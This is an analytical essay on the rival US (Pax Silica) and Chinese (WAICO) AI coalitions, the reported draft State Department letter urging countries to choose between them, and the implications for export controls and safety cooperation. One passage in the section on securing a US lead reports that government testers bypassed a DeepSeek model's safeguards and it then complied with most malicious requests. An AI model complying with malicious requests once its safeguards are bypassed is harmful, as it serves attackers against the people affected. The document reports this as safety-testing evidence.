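# Pressure to join a US or Chinese AI bloc, and what it does to international safety cooperation

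## The two AI coalitions and the demand that countries choose

Since December 2025 the United States and China have each formed an artificial intelligence (AI) bloc, a group of states organised around one great power's AI technology, supply chains and rules. The American bloc, Pax Silica, is a non-binding coalition on the supply chains that AI depends on, and about 25 governments have joined it. The Chinese bloc, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a treaty body based in Shanghai. Thirty-seven states signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

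Nothing in the founding texts of either group stops a government from joining both, but some US officials wanted to change that. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a June US statement on "AI Opportunity" (*US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China*, Michael West Media, 2026). The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". It warned that a country that also signed up to a competing framework would lose its place in the American coalition.

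The passages that Reuters published refer to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" but do not name China. A US official told Reuters anonymously that the point was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

The draft carried no date, and Reuters could not find out when the State Department meant to send it or whether officials would change the wording first. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, published by The Next Web, dates the Reuters story to 14 August. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that it sent the letter. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some officials wanted in the summer of 2026, but rather weak evidence of settled US policy.

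It is still the clearest written example of forced alignment in AI, meaning pressure on a state to join one bloc and stay out of the other, backed by a threat to withhold something the state wants. "Alignment" here means a state siding with a bloc, not the alignment of AI systems with human aims. How much the threat would matter depends on what the two coalitions give their members.

### Stacks, weights, controls and hedging

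The industry calls the layers that make up AI the stack: minerals, chips, data centres, cloud services, models and, at the top, applications. A hospital chatbot that summarises patient notes, for example, runs on a model trained on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. A factory in Taiwan probably made those chips, and it needed lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on them. In *Pax Silica*, the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points along the chip supply chain at which a single region holds over 65% of the world market. China, for instance, does almost 90% of the world's rare-earth refining.

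Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That leaves about a tenth for everyone else. In this debate, a middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot supply its own AI technology from chips to models. On these figures, nearly every country with any weight is a middle power and has to get part of its AI technology from elsewhere.

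Models are easier to get than the other layers of AI. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt it. Alibaba's Qwen family is the leading Chinese example. *The U.S. government wants allies to pick a side* (Lazarus, 2026) cites a count by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Downloads are not users, since one company's software may fetch the same file many times, but repeat downloads are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Open-weight models appeal to governments worried about being cut off because the supplier cannot take back a copy that is already on the buyer's machines. But the buyer still needs chips to run the model, and the supplier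 can stop releasing new ones. Reuters reported in the summer of 2026 that Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

The United States and China both apply export controls to the chip trade, legally requiring government permission before a listed item goes abroad. Governments can loosen these controls as well as tighten them. Until December 2025, the only Nvidia AI chip of its generation that US rules allowed into China was the H20, a deliberately weakened design. That month Washington allowed sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The United States also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. According to Elcano, this rule and direct pressure from Washington led firms in allied countries to give up sales to China. In 2023 China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two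 metals used in chipmaking. These controls have a precedent in CoCom, the committee through which Western states jointly controlled exports to communist countries for most of the Cold War.

A state that fears being cut off can hedge by keeping useful ties with rival powers, so that no single power can cut it off, much as a company pays for a second supplier to have a fallback. The standard example is Kazakhstan, which has signed up to both coalitions. According to Reuters, the Kazakh case caused the alarm in Washington.

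### What Pax Silica members promise and receive

Seven governments founded Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Their declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is barely two pages long. In it, the signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek", "understand" and "endeavor", but they do not commit to any specific action by a specific date.

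The signatories agree to work together on "strategic stacks", which cover software, frontier models, networks, chips, manufacturing, logistics, minerals and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to act against overcapacity and dumping, complaints that Western governments usually direct at China, though the signatories did not name it here either. On export controls, they go no further than stating the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, wording that leaves each government with its own rules. In return, they say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology that is shaping the AI economy.

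The declaration sets up no secretariat, dues, voting or expulsion procedure, and it contains nothing about membership of other organisations. According to the August letter, signing Pax Silica is incompatible with membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. This is a new condition, and the governments that signed before August 2026 did not agree to it in the declaration.

Elcano concludes that Pax Silica is more a political message than a set of policies. In its reading, allies become part of the stack and come first in a shortage, while other countries remain clients who can buy chips and models on terms Washington sets. Nobody has yet had occasion to test this interpretation. If it is right, excluded countries would lose priority in a shortage, which may be worth more than anything the declaration promises.

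Membership has brought few tangible benefits so far. Members have access to shared investment opportunities, and in March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times, a news site on US federal agencies, could not establish how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). A planned cargo-verification system, starting with Panama's ports and customs, would let approved shipments of chips and minerals clear faster. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million for it, but the public grant listing put estimated total funding at $0.

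In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the coalition, but he too finds "few tangible outcomes to date". He lists a training scheme with Stanford University and a proposed industrial park in the Philippines alongside the Panama project, and warns that partners will drift away without clear benefits. He also points out that the Panama system's real-time tracking could help enforce export controls. The project would therefore both speed up members' trade and give Washington a better view of where the chips go.

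Bean describes the structure as hub-and-spoke, with one common declaration followed by separate bilateral deals between the United States and each partner. This lets Washington ask one country for minerals and another for port access. It also makes membership worth a good deal more to some countries than to others, so a threat of exclusion would not worry them all equally.

### Who has joined, and the European signature

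At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten more partners joined. Five were Latin American countries (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina), four were European (the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Union itself), and the tenth was Kazakhstan. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24 after that meeting. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, counted 25 by August in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The totals differ partly because Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but did not sign the declaration.

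The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and the United Kingdom had been a member from the start. Some accounts leave Europe out and are wrong or out of date. The Next Web, writing about the draft letter, observed that Reuters had named no European member and wondered whether any European capital would receive a copy. Elcano, writing earlier, described the EU as a guest. The Commission said that signing would help Europe's own "tech sovereignty", and it signed shortly after a package of measures to build up the European chip industry. That is an odd reason to join a coalition whose leader wants partners to commit to an American-led system, and it suggests that members have not all joined for the same reason.

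### The looser AI Opportunity statement

The June summit also produced the second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose signatories the State Department put on its address list. The statement is available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A government can sign it without joining the Pax Silica coalition, though reports often conflate the two.

It is softer than the declaration. The signatories "express our desire" for an approach to AI that favours entrepreneurs, with light regulation, joint research on energy and minerals, easier flows of venture capital and wider access to computing power. They will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to other countries, and they want innovation in trusted models, both open and closed. Reuters describes the commitment as symbolic.

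Tanner and colleagues count 35 signatories, including the United States. If Reuters took its figure of 35 from the same list, the letter had at most 34 foreign addressees.

A larger problem is that the drafters could not threaten every recipient with the loss of Pax Silica membership. By ITIF's count, Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026 and the Opportunity statement had 35, so at least ten of the addressees were outside the coalition. For those governments, the letter would have made staying out of WAICO a condition of joining Pax Silica. That is a weaker form of pressure, and it would have applied to the countries that had so far kept their distance from the coalition.

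### An inner group at San Francisco

The State Department took a narrower approach in November 2026, when Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, convened a meeting it called a Founders Retreat. On 15 November, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

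Those are the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. The ten partners that joined in June are all missing, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. The name of the meeting may fully explain this, although India, Qatar and the Emirates were not founders either. But the Dutch absence is a real gap in a text about protecting technology, because the Netherlands is home to ASML.

The ten governments agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an agency report in the Deccan Chronicle. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last group is the most likely to address the declaration's concern about unauthorised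 transfers of technology. The signatories again did not name China, and Bureaucracy Times notes that they left open how they would carry out any of this.

The Chinese reaction was nonetheless sharp. In Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), Zhang Mengran and Zhong Jianli accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. "Small circle" is fair as a description, since ten of the coalition's roughly 25 members did form a smaller group. The blockade accusation is premature, because proposing a working group does not block shipments.

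### WAICO, a treaty body open to all states

China proposed its organisation well before Pax Silica existed. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, dates the proposal to 26 July 2025 and presents it as a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping raised it again at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn.

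Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Eight more states followed within about two weeks, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

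The best account of the agreement's contents comes from Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI, which excludes military systems. Members are to match supply with demand among themselves, build skills, encourage open-source development and coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards. The organisation has two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals.

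The Council works by consensus. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. Because a quorum is two-thirds of all members, a minority of the full membership could in principle bind the rest. These rules give China no veto, but it will hardly need one as the host, main sponsor and largest technology supplier.

Signing the agreement does not by itself make a state a member. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, and Magliveras points out that with three members, two would be a quorum and a single vote in favour could settle a matter if the other state abstained. If the other state voted against, the vote would fall short of the required two-thirds. He thinks the low threshold was meant to get the organisation started early, and that its future will be in doubt if further ratifications come slowly.

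Membership is open to every state. Magliveras finds no requirement in the agreement other than the Council's approval of the application, and a member can leave on a year's notice. He doubts that Western governments will join, partly because the EU already has binding AI rules, and he thinks the organisers were seeking members in Asia, Africa and Latin America anyway.

China's coalition, WAICO, rests on a treaty with dues and a notice period, and admits any state that its Council approves. The American coalition, Pax Silica, rests on a non-binding declaration, yet it is the one for which officials have considered demanding exclusivity. One reason may be that the two leaders have different things to withhold. Washington controls access to the most advanced chips and can ration them. China's best-known offer is open-weight models, which any government can download without joining WAICO and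 which a member would keep if it were expelled.

### Where the positions part

The people arguing over the August draft disagree about facts as well as aims, and their factual disagreements are mostly about four questions. One is whether pressure on third countries keeps technology and resources from the rival. Reuters reports that the letter is meant to deny China what it needs to build the most advanced AI, while critics reply that the goods will get through anyway and the customers will resent the pressure. Another is how the states in between respond when a great power tells them to choose. They may comply, keep hedging more quietly, or join the other side.

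The remaining two concern safety. Governments in rival blocs might still agree on a safety standard, which specifies how developers should test, document or safeguard an AI system, or the split might leave the world with two sets of tests whose results can't be compared. And when an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, the government that learns of it first has to decide whether to tell a rival. Reporting an incident requires more trust than sharing a standard, because the report also shows the rival where the government's own systems are weak.

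## The case for making countries choose

No US official appears to have set out the full argument for exclusivity in public. Its parts appear in speeches by Jacob Helberg (who runs Pax Silica), an anonymous official's remarks to Reuters, a Senate bill, think-tank panels and a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The combined argument is roughly that the United States has technology other countries badly want, so it can attach conditions. Staying out of the Chinese coalition is a reasonable condition, because a state in both could pass chips, know-how or minerals to China, and because governments with promises to both sides will not keep to a common policy on export controls. A bloc that stays united is a big enough market to set the rules for everyone else. It also helps the United States stay ahead of China, and a secure lead leaves time to make AI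 safe.

Of these people, only the anonymous official and whoever drafted the August letter conclude that countries must choose. The others make claims used in the argument for that conclusion, and Helberg has also said things that suggest countries don't have to choose.

### Access in return for conditions

Helberg thinks most countries should not try to build their own AI. In his June 2026 essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he attacks the policy of building home-grown versions of the whole stack. According to Decode39's summary in *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*, he argues that countries that do this spend enormous sums reproducing technology that already exists. He would rather have allies specialise, with one supplying computing power and others minerals or manufacturing.

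If he is right, access to American technology saves a government a great deal of money, which makes some conditions worth accepting. Helberg described those conditions at the Hudson Institute in January 2026. Under his "trust but verify" approach, partners would adopt "very specific, pretty strict standards" and technical safeguards. He also called tariffs "probably our biggest source of leverage", since Americans are 5% of the world's consumers but account for 30% of its consumption.

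The anonymous official went further, doubting in the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post that countries could "credibly position themselves as trusted partners" while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. A stronger version of this argument, which the official did not give, is that a government that plans to play both sides will not want to give up WAICO. Giving it up is therefore some evidence of good faith, unlike signing a non-binding declaration.

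The best objection to Helberg's argument is that countries may have a cheaper alternative than he assumes. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that countries which resent American conditions might build a "functional, mid-tier AI stack" together, accepting weaker technology in return for some independence. Helberg would presumably reply that this is the waste he has in mind. That is a good answer to a country planning to train its own frontier model, but it is less convincing if the country intends to download an open-weight model and adapt it.

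### The instruments of pressure

Washington's main tool is the export licence, which the Commerce Department can refuse or grant with conditions. A refusal stops only future deliveries. Chips already in a data centre keep working, so the damage builds up slowly as newer chips outperform them. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. On that estimate, in a little under four years a country cut off today would be using chips about a quarter as powerful as the newest ones.

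In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to turn licensing into a worldwide system with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule placed 18 close allies in Tier 1, which had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes went into Tier 3 and could get none. Tier 2 included all other countries, among them India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen.

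Through 2027, each Tier 2 country could import a total amount of computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry standard. CSIS estimates that this many chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Because the cap counted processing power, it allowed fewer chips as they improved. It would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. American cloud companies with a general authorisation could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one Tier 2 country.

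A company based in a Tier 2 country could go well past the cap, to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, if it met strict security standards and showed that it was cutting its supply-chain ties to China. This was forced alignment applied to companies, and the reward was chips, which are worth much more than a seat in a coalition.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, so the caps were never tested. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the caps had already offended the United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, which objected to the idea that they had to stay a generation behind the frontier. All three have since joined Pax Silica, which has no tiers or caps.

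Investment gives Washington something else to withhold. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg announced plans at the June 2026 summit for a joint US-Kazakh "economic security zone" to protect mineral supplies. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. Canceling the zone would be an obvious threat, although Reuters does not report that the draft letter mentions it. A threat to withhold investment would not worry every member, because some are investors themselves. The Atlantic Council counts at least three that have committed sovereign wealth fund money to the coalition.

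Some members of Congress would rather pay countries to buy American. Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026) describes a bill by Senators Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican. It would set up a State Department office with a $500 million fund to subsidise allied governments' purchases of American models, chips, cloud services and telecoms equipment. The senators argue that governments buy Chinese technology because it is cheap, and then depend on suppliers whose government "may compel access to data, networks, or systems". A subsidy addresses the price directly without punishing anyone. But the fund is small compared with the $213 billion China put into its Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2025, which is more than 400 times as much, although most of that has nothing to do with AI.

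The newest and fastest instrument is access to the strongest models. These run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can cut off a foreign user within hours. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing only unspecified national security grounds (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*). Anthropic complied, and foreign users regained access three weeks later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* says the department can withdraw access again at its discretion.

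### An unreliable supplier

That episode is the strongest evidence against making countries choose. The seven founders had belonged to Pax Silica for six months when the ban began, and neither Seth nor Axios reports any exemption for them. The European Union signed the declaration on 25 June, while the ban still applied to its citizens. A government that gives up its Chinese options in return for American technology therefore has to consider that it could later lose access to that technology.

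Some former US officials share the worry. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, who advised the commerce secretary on technology, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Daniel Remler, formerly of the State Department, said the industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. The ban was one of several reversals. Within 18 months, Washington announced the Diffusion Rule, dropped it, loosened chip sales to China and then shut allies out of two American models.

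Helberg told Seth that the ban protected vital infrastructure in the US and allied countries from cyberattacks, and he described the three weeks as a process for releasing the models safely. The danger was real, since Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Helberg defended the reason for the ban without addressing how Washington imposed it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

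A supporter of exclusivity could accept all this and ask for a better bargain, in which members give up WAICO in exchange for guaranteed access. That would be a much stronger position, but the founding declaration does not guarantee anyone access.

### Exclusion is not a chip cut-off

Much of the alarm about the draft letter comes from confusing exclusion from Pax Silica with losing access to chips. Reuters reported exclusion as the penalty and did not mention chips as part of it. The State Department manages Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department issues export licences under separate rules, and nothing in the declaration makes a licence depend on membership. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, the country would lose its place in shared projects and perhaps the economic security zone, but it could still apply for chips.

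Chip licences and membership could become connected in practice. Officials deciding on a licence will consider whether the buyer is trustworthy, and they might count expulsion for joining a Chinese organisation against it, though this is a guess about how they would behave. The connection matters because the case for exclusivity relies on countries' need for chips, which they cannot easily get elsewhere, while the reported penalty is the loss of a membership that has so far brought few tangible benefits.

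### What a dual member might pass on

Helberg told his Hudson audience that selling technology abroad always reduces the seller's "qualitative edge", because more people end up with the technology. He still wants to sell widely, while preventing what he called "technology leakage" to buyers Washington does not trust. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns of leaks through smuggled chips, Chinese companies renting banned chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. The State Department has told its diplomats to raise distillation with governments around the world, as Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reported.

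Neither Helberg nor Anthropic says that joining WAICO makes any of this more likely, but the argument depends on that claim. It is plausible in some cases. A government that works with Chinese engineers on joint projects, or runs Chinese equipment beside American servers, gives those engineers more chances to learn something.

But the leaks Anthropic lists run through companies, brokers and user accounts, and none of them depends on a treaty. In early 2025, before China proposed WAICO, CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can isolate hardware supply chains but that software leaks too easily for a complete split.

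Helberg's remarks are the best evidence against demanding exclusivity on minerals. At Hudson, a Japanese journalist asked him about countries on good terms with China, including Kazakhstan. He replied that minerals are "just not that sensitive", and that to compete "you have to meet people where they are". Asked about partners that had also done business with China, he said anyone who applied a purity test "would quickly run out of friends".

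His defenders can fairly point out that he said this six months before Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement, and that joining a rival's organisation is a bigger step than trading with the rival. They can also say the aim has widened. Reuters reports that the United States hopes to "starve China of resources", which is a reason to care where Kazakh minerals go even if the minerals are not secret. Even so, a Kazakh mine can sell to China whether or not its government belongs to WAICO, and Washington would need a contract or an export rule to stop the sale.

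### Holding a common line on export controls

An export control works badly if buyers can get the same item from another country, so Washington has good reason to want its partners to control the same things. Reuters describes joint export controls as one of Pax Silica's aims. Helberg said at Hudson that members first need a shared idea of what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He said the United States was making a "generational decision" to integrate its supply chains with theirs and did not want to learn that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port.

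He did not say that membership must be exclusive. The claim that coordinating controls requires exclusivity is an inference from the draft letter's line that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing".

Recent history counts against this argument. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* lists the controls that allied governments adopted in 2024. France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain and Australia all tightened their rules between February and August, several of them on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors, and the United States expanded its own in September. Each country acted separately, without an AI coalition or a ban on joining other groups. Rivals can also belong to the same body. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, in the 2000s.

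The same history supports a decent reply. The "minus one" in the CSIS title is Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral group for controls on arms and dual-use technology. Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia can block new controls, and the other members have had to act outside it. That is a strong argument for keeping China out of Pax Silica but a weaker one for expelling Kazakhstan, because Pax Silica has no voting procedure and a reluctant member has nothing to veto. The governments in the 2024 list were also close allies that mostly agreed already. It is much less certain that a hedging state would follow them, and a promise to leave WAICO would not by itself give that state the customs officers and inspectors it needs to enforce a control.

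### A market large enough to set the rules

Helberg wants American-led systems to be "the global default", and he compares AI to app stores, where the store with the most apps wins. As with other technologies, if most banks and hospitals run on American clouds and models, programmers everywhere write software to fit them, and companies outside the bloc adopt its technical and security requirements so they can sell to it. Anthropic describes a cycle in which a lead in AI attracts allies, and the allies enlarge both the market and "the coalition setting global AI norms".

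But exclusivity makes this market smaller, because a strict rule would keep out all the WAICO signatories that refused to withdraw. By the app-store logic, Washington should want those countries included.

A supporter can answer that a country running on Chinese equipment is not really part of the American market. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official now at a commission that advises Congress on China, warned on a panel in June 2026 of a "Huawei model on steroids". She meant that poorer countries could rely on cheap Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. This worry is serious for data centres and networks, but less so for models, which companies mix freely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Perplexity, an American AI company, offers its subscribers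 a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

The members of Pax Silica also disagree about what the rules should be. Helberg said at Hudson that Washington and the EU "deeply diverge" on software and AI, and a week after the EU signed the declaration, its spokesman said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The coalition has no common AI rulebook to spread, though it might still spread common security requirements, where Helberg sees more agreement.

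### A lead that leaves time for safety

The last premise comes from people whose main concern is dangerous AI. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly through tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

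Anthropic backs this with evidence about Chinese safety practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is well ahead. In May 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a similar claim, that a US-China safety protocol was possible only because of the American lead. Axios put that lead at about eight months, citing a Commerce Department analysis of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

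Anthropic does not ask for exclusive membership, so its argument, too, supports making countries choose only if exclusivity would lengthen the lead. Exclusivity would do that only if it closed leaks or kept resources from China, so this premise is no stronger than the ones about leakage and export controls. Anthropic also sells the models whose export it wants Washington to promote. That does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

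Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others. This supports him only indirectly, because the result concerns the number of competitors, while Anthropic's claim concerns the gap between them. A simpler objection is that even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, several American companies share the frontier and would still be racing one another. A lead over China would give them time for safety work only if somebody made them use it that way. Washington can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones, though the same administration wants its partners to sign up to light regulation.

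Ding's other point is harder to answer. He writes that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, especially if governments later want to use the chips themselves to check compliance. He grants that the controls might still be justified, but he wants their supporters to consider this harm.

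## The case for dealing with both sides

The Chinese government and many analysts in the middle powers think a state should be free to deal with both Washington and Beijing. China argues that every state has the right to choose its own technology, while the analysts argue that a country with a single supplier is easy to coerce. One can accept the analysts' argument while doubting that China respects the right it asserts.

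### Digital sovereignty

China filed its fullest statement of the principle at the UN in July 2026, about three weeks before Reuters reported on the American draft letter. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the foreign ministry writes that all countries have the right to choose "AI technologies, products, and services" for themselves, and that "No country should be forced to take sides." It also asks countries not to seek technological monopoly or "exclusionary arrangements". The ministry calls this principle digital sovereignty. In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), it presents the principle as a development of "cyber sovereignty", its older claim that each state may govern the internet within its own borders.

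The idea predates both coalitions. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces it to an October 2023 initiative in which China asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying them with AI. Xi Jinping expressed the same idea in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called AI development "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo.

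Sovereignty here means both that no foreign power may tell a government what to buy and that the government is in charge at home. The position paper insists on the government's "leading role" and warns against letting private companies govern in place of states. A democracy could agree with China about foreign pressure but reject its view of who should control AI domestically.

China also claims that an organisation open to all serves poorer states better. Xi said that WAICO answers the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and António Guterres told the same audience that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The need is real. A UN report cited in Yang's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (2026) found that more than a billion people use AI chatbots every week, but that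 poorer countries lag far behind.

China's offers so far are fairly modest. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes an action plan covering eight areas, including access to computing power, open-source development and training. The most concrete promise is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Stanciuc puts WAICO's membership at 38 by mid-August. If China gave every place to its 37 fellow members, each would get about 27 a year. Still, Pax Silica is a supply-chain coalition, and a poor country with no minerals, ports or factories to contribute has little reason to expect an invitation.

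### China's own controls

China also uses other countries' dependence as leverage. In April 2025 its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Within weeks, some carmakers abroad had to pause production because they could not get magnets and, since China dominates refining, had few other suppliers. The ministry is still tightening enforcement, and in June 2026 it published new procedures for handling tip-offs about illegal exports of strategic minerals (MOFCOM, 2026).

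China has targeted Japan more directly. In a notice of 24 February 2026, MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 20 Japanese entities, including the shipbuilding and aero-engine arms of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, saying they were helping to strengthen Japan's military. The notice also forbade foreigners to pass Chinese-made dual-use goods on to these entities. Through this re-export control, China claims authority over what buyers abroad later do with its goods, much as the US does over foreign goods made with US technology. Five months later, however, China asked UN members to keep digital supply chains "open, secure and stable".

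Beijing usually defends its measures as retaliation, which is a fair description of some of them. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States and put seven American companies on a sanctions list, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that studies export controls. Washington had just restricted a range of foreign-made equipment and barred imports from 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. But the ministry justified the February measures by Japan's military build-up, not by any Japanese restriction on trade with China.

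China is now considering export controls on AI models too. Officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to models, including open ones, Reuters reported in July 2026 (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times). Three months later, the government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions, according to Chan (*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

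The controls would have wide exemptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would not apply to technology that is already public, or to foreigners who use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, which connect a customer's software to a model on the developer's servers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision a regular part of trade management that "does not target any specific country or region".

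Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to state television said companies could carry on "as usual". Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November.

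So far the draft is much milder than the American ban of June 2026. But it exempts online services, which a supplier can switch off, and regulates the transfer of models that a buyer could keep. A government that wants independence would need the reverse. To get the next generation of those models, buyers may need Beijing's permission as well as the developer's goodwill.

That goodwill may also have a commercial motive. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, treats open models as an industrial strategy in which low prices and permissive licences win users and influence over technical standards. If that is right, Chinese companies have good reason to be generous while they are behind, but would have less reason if they caught up.

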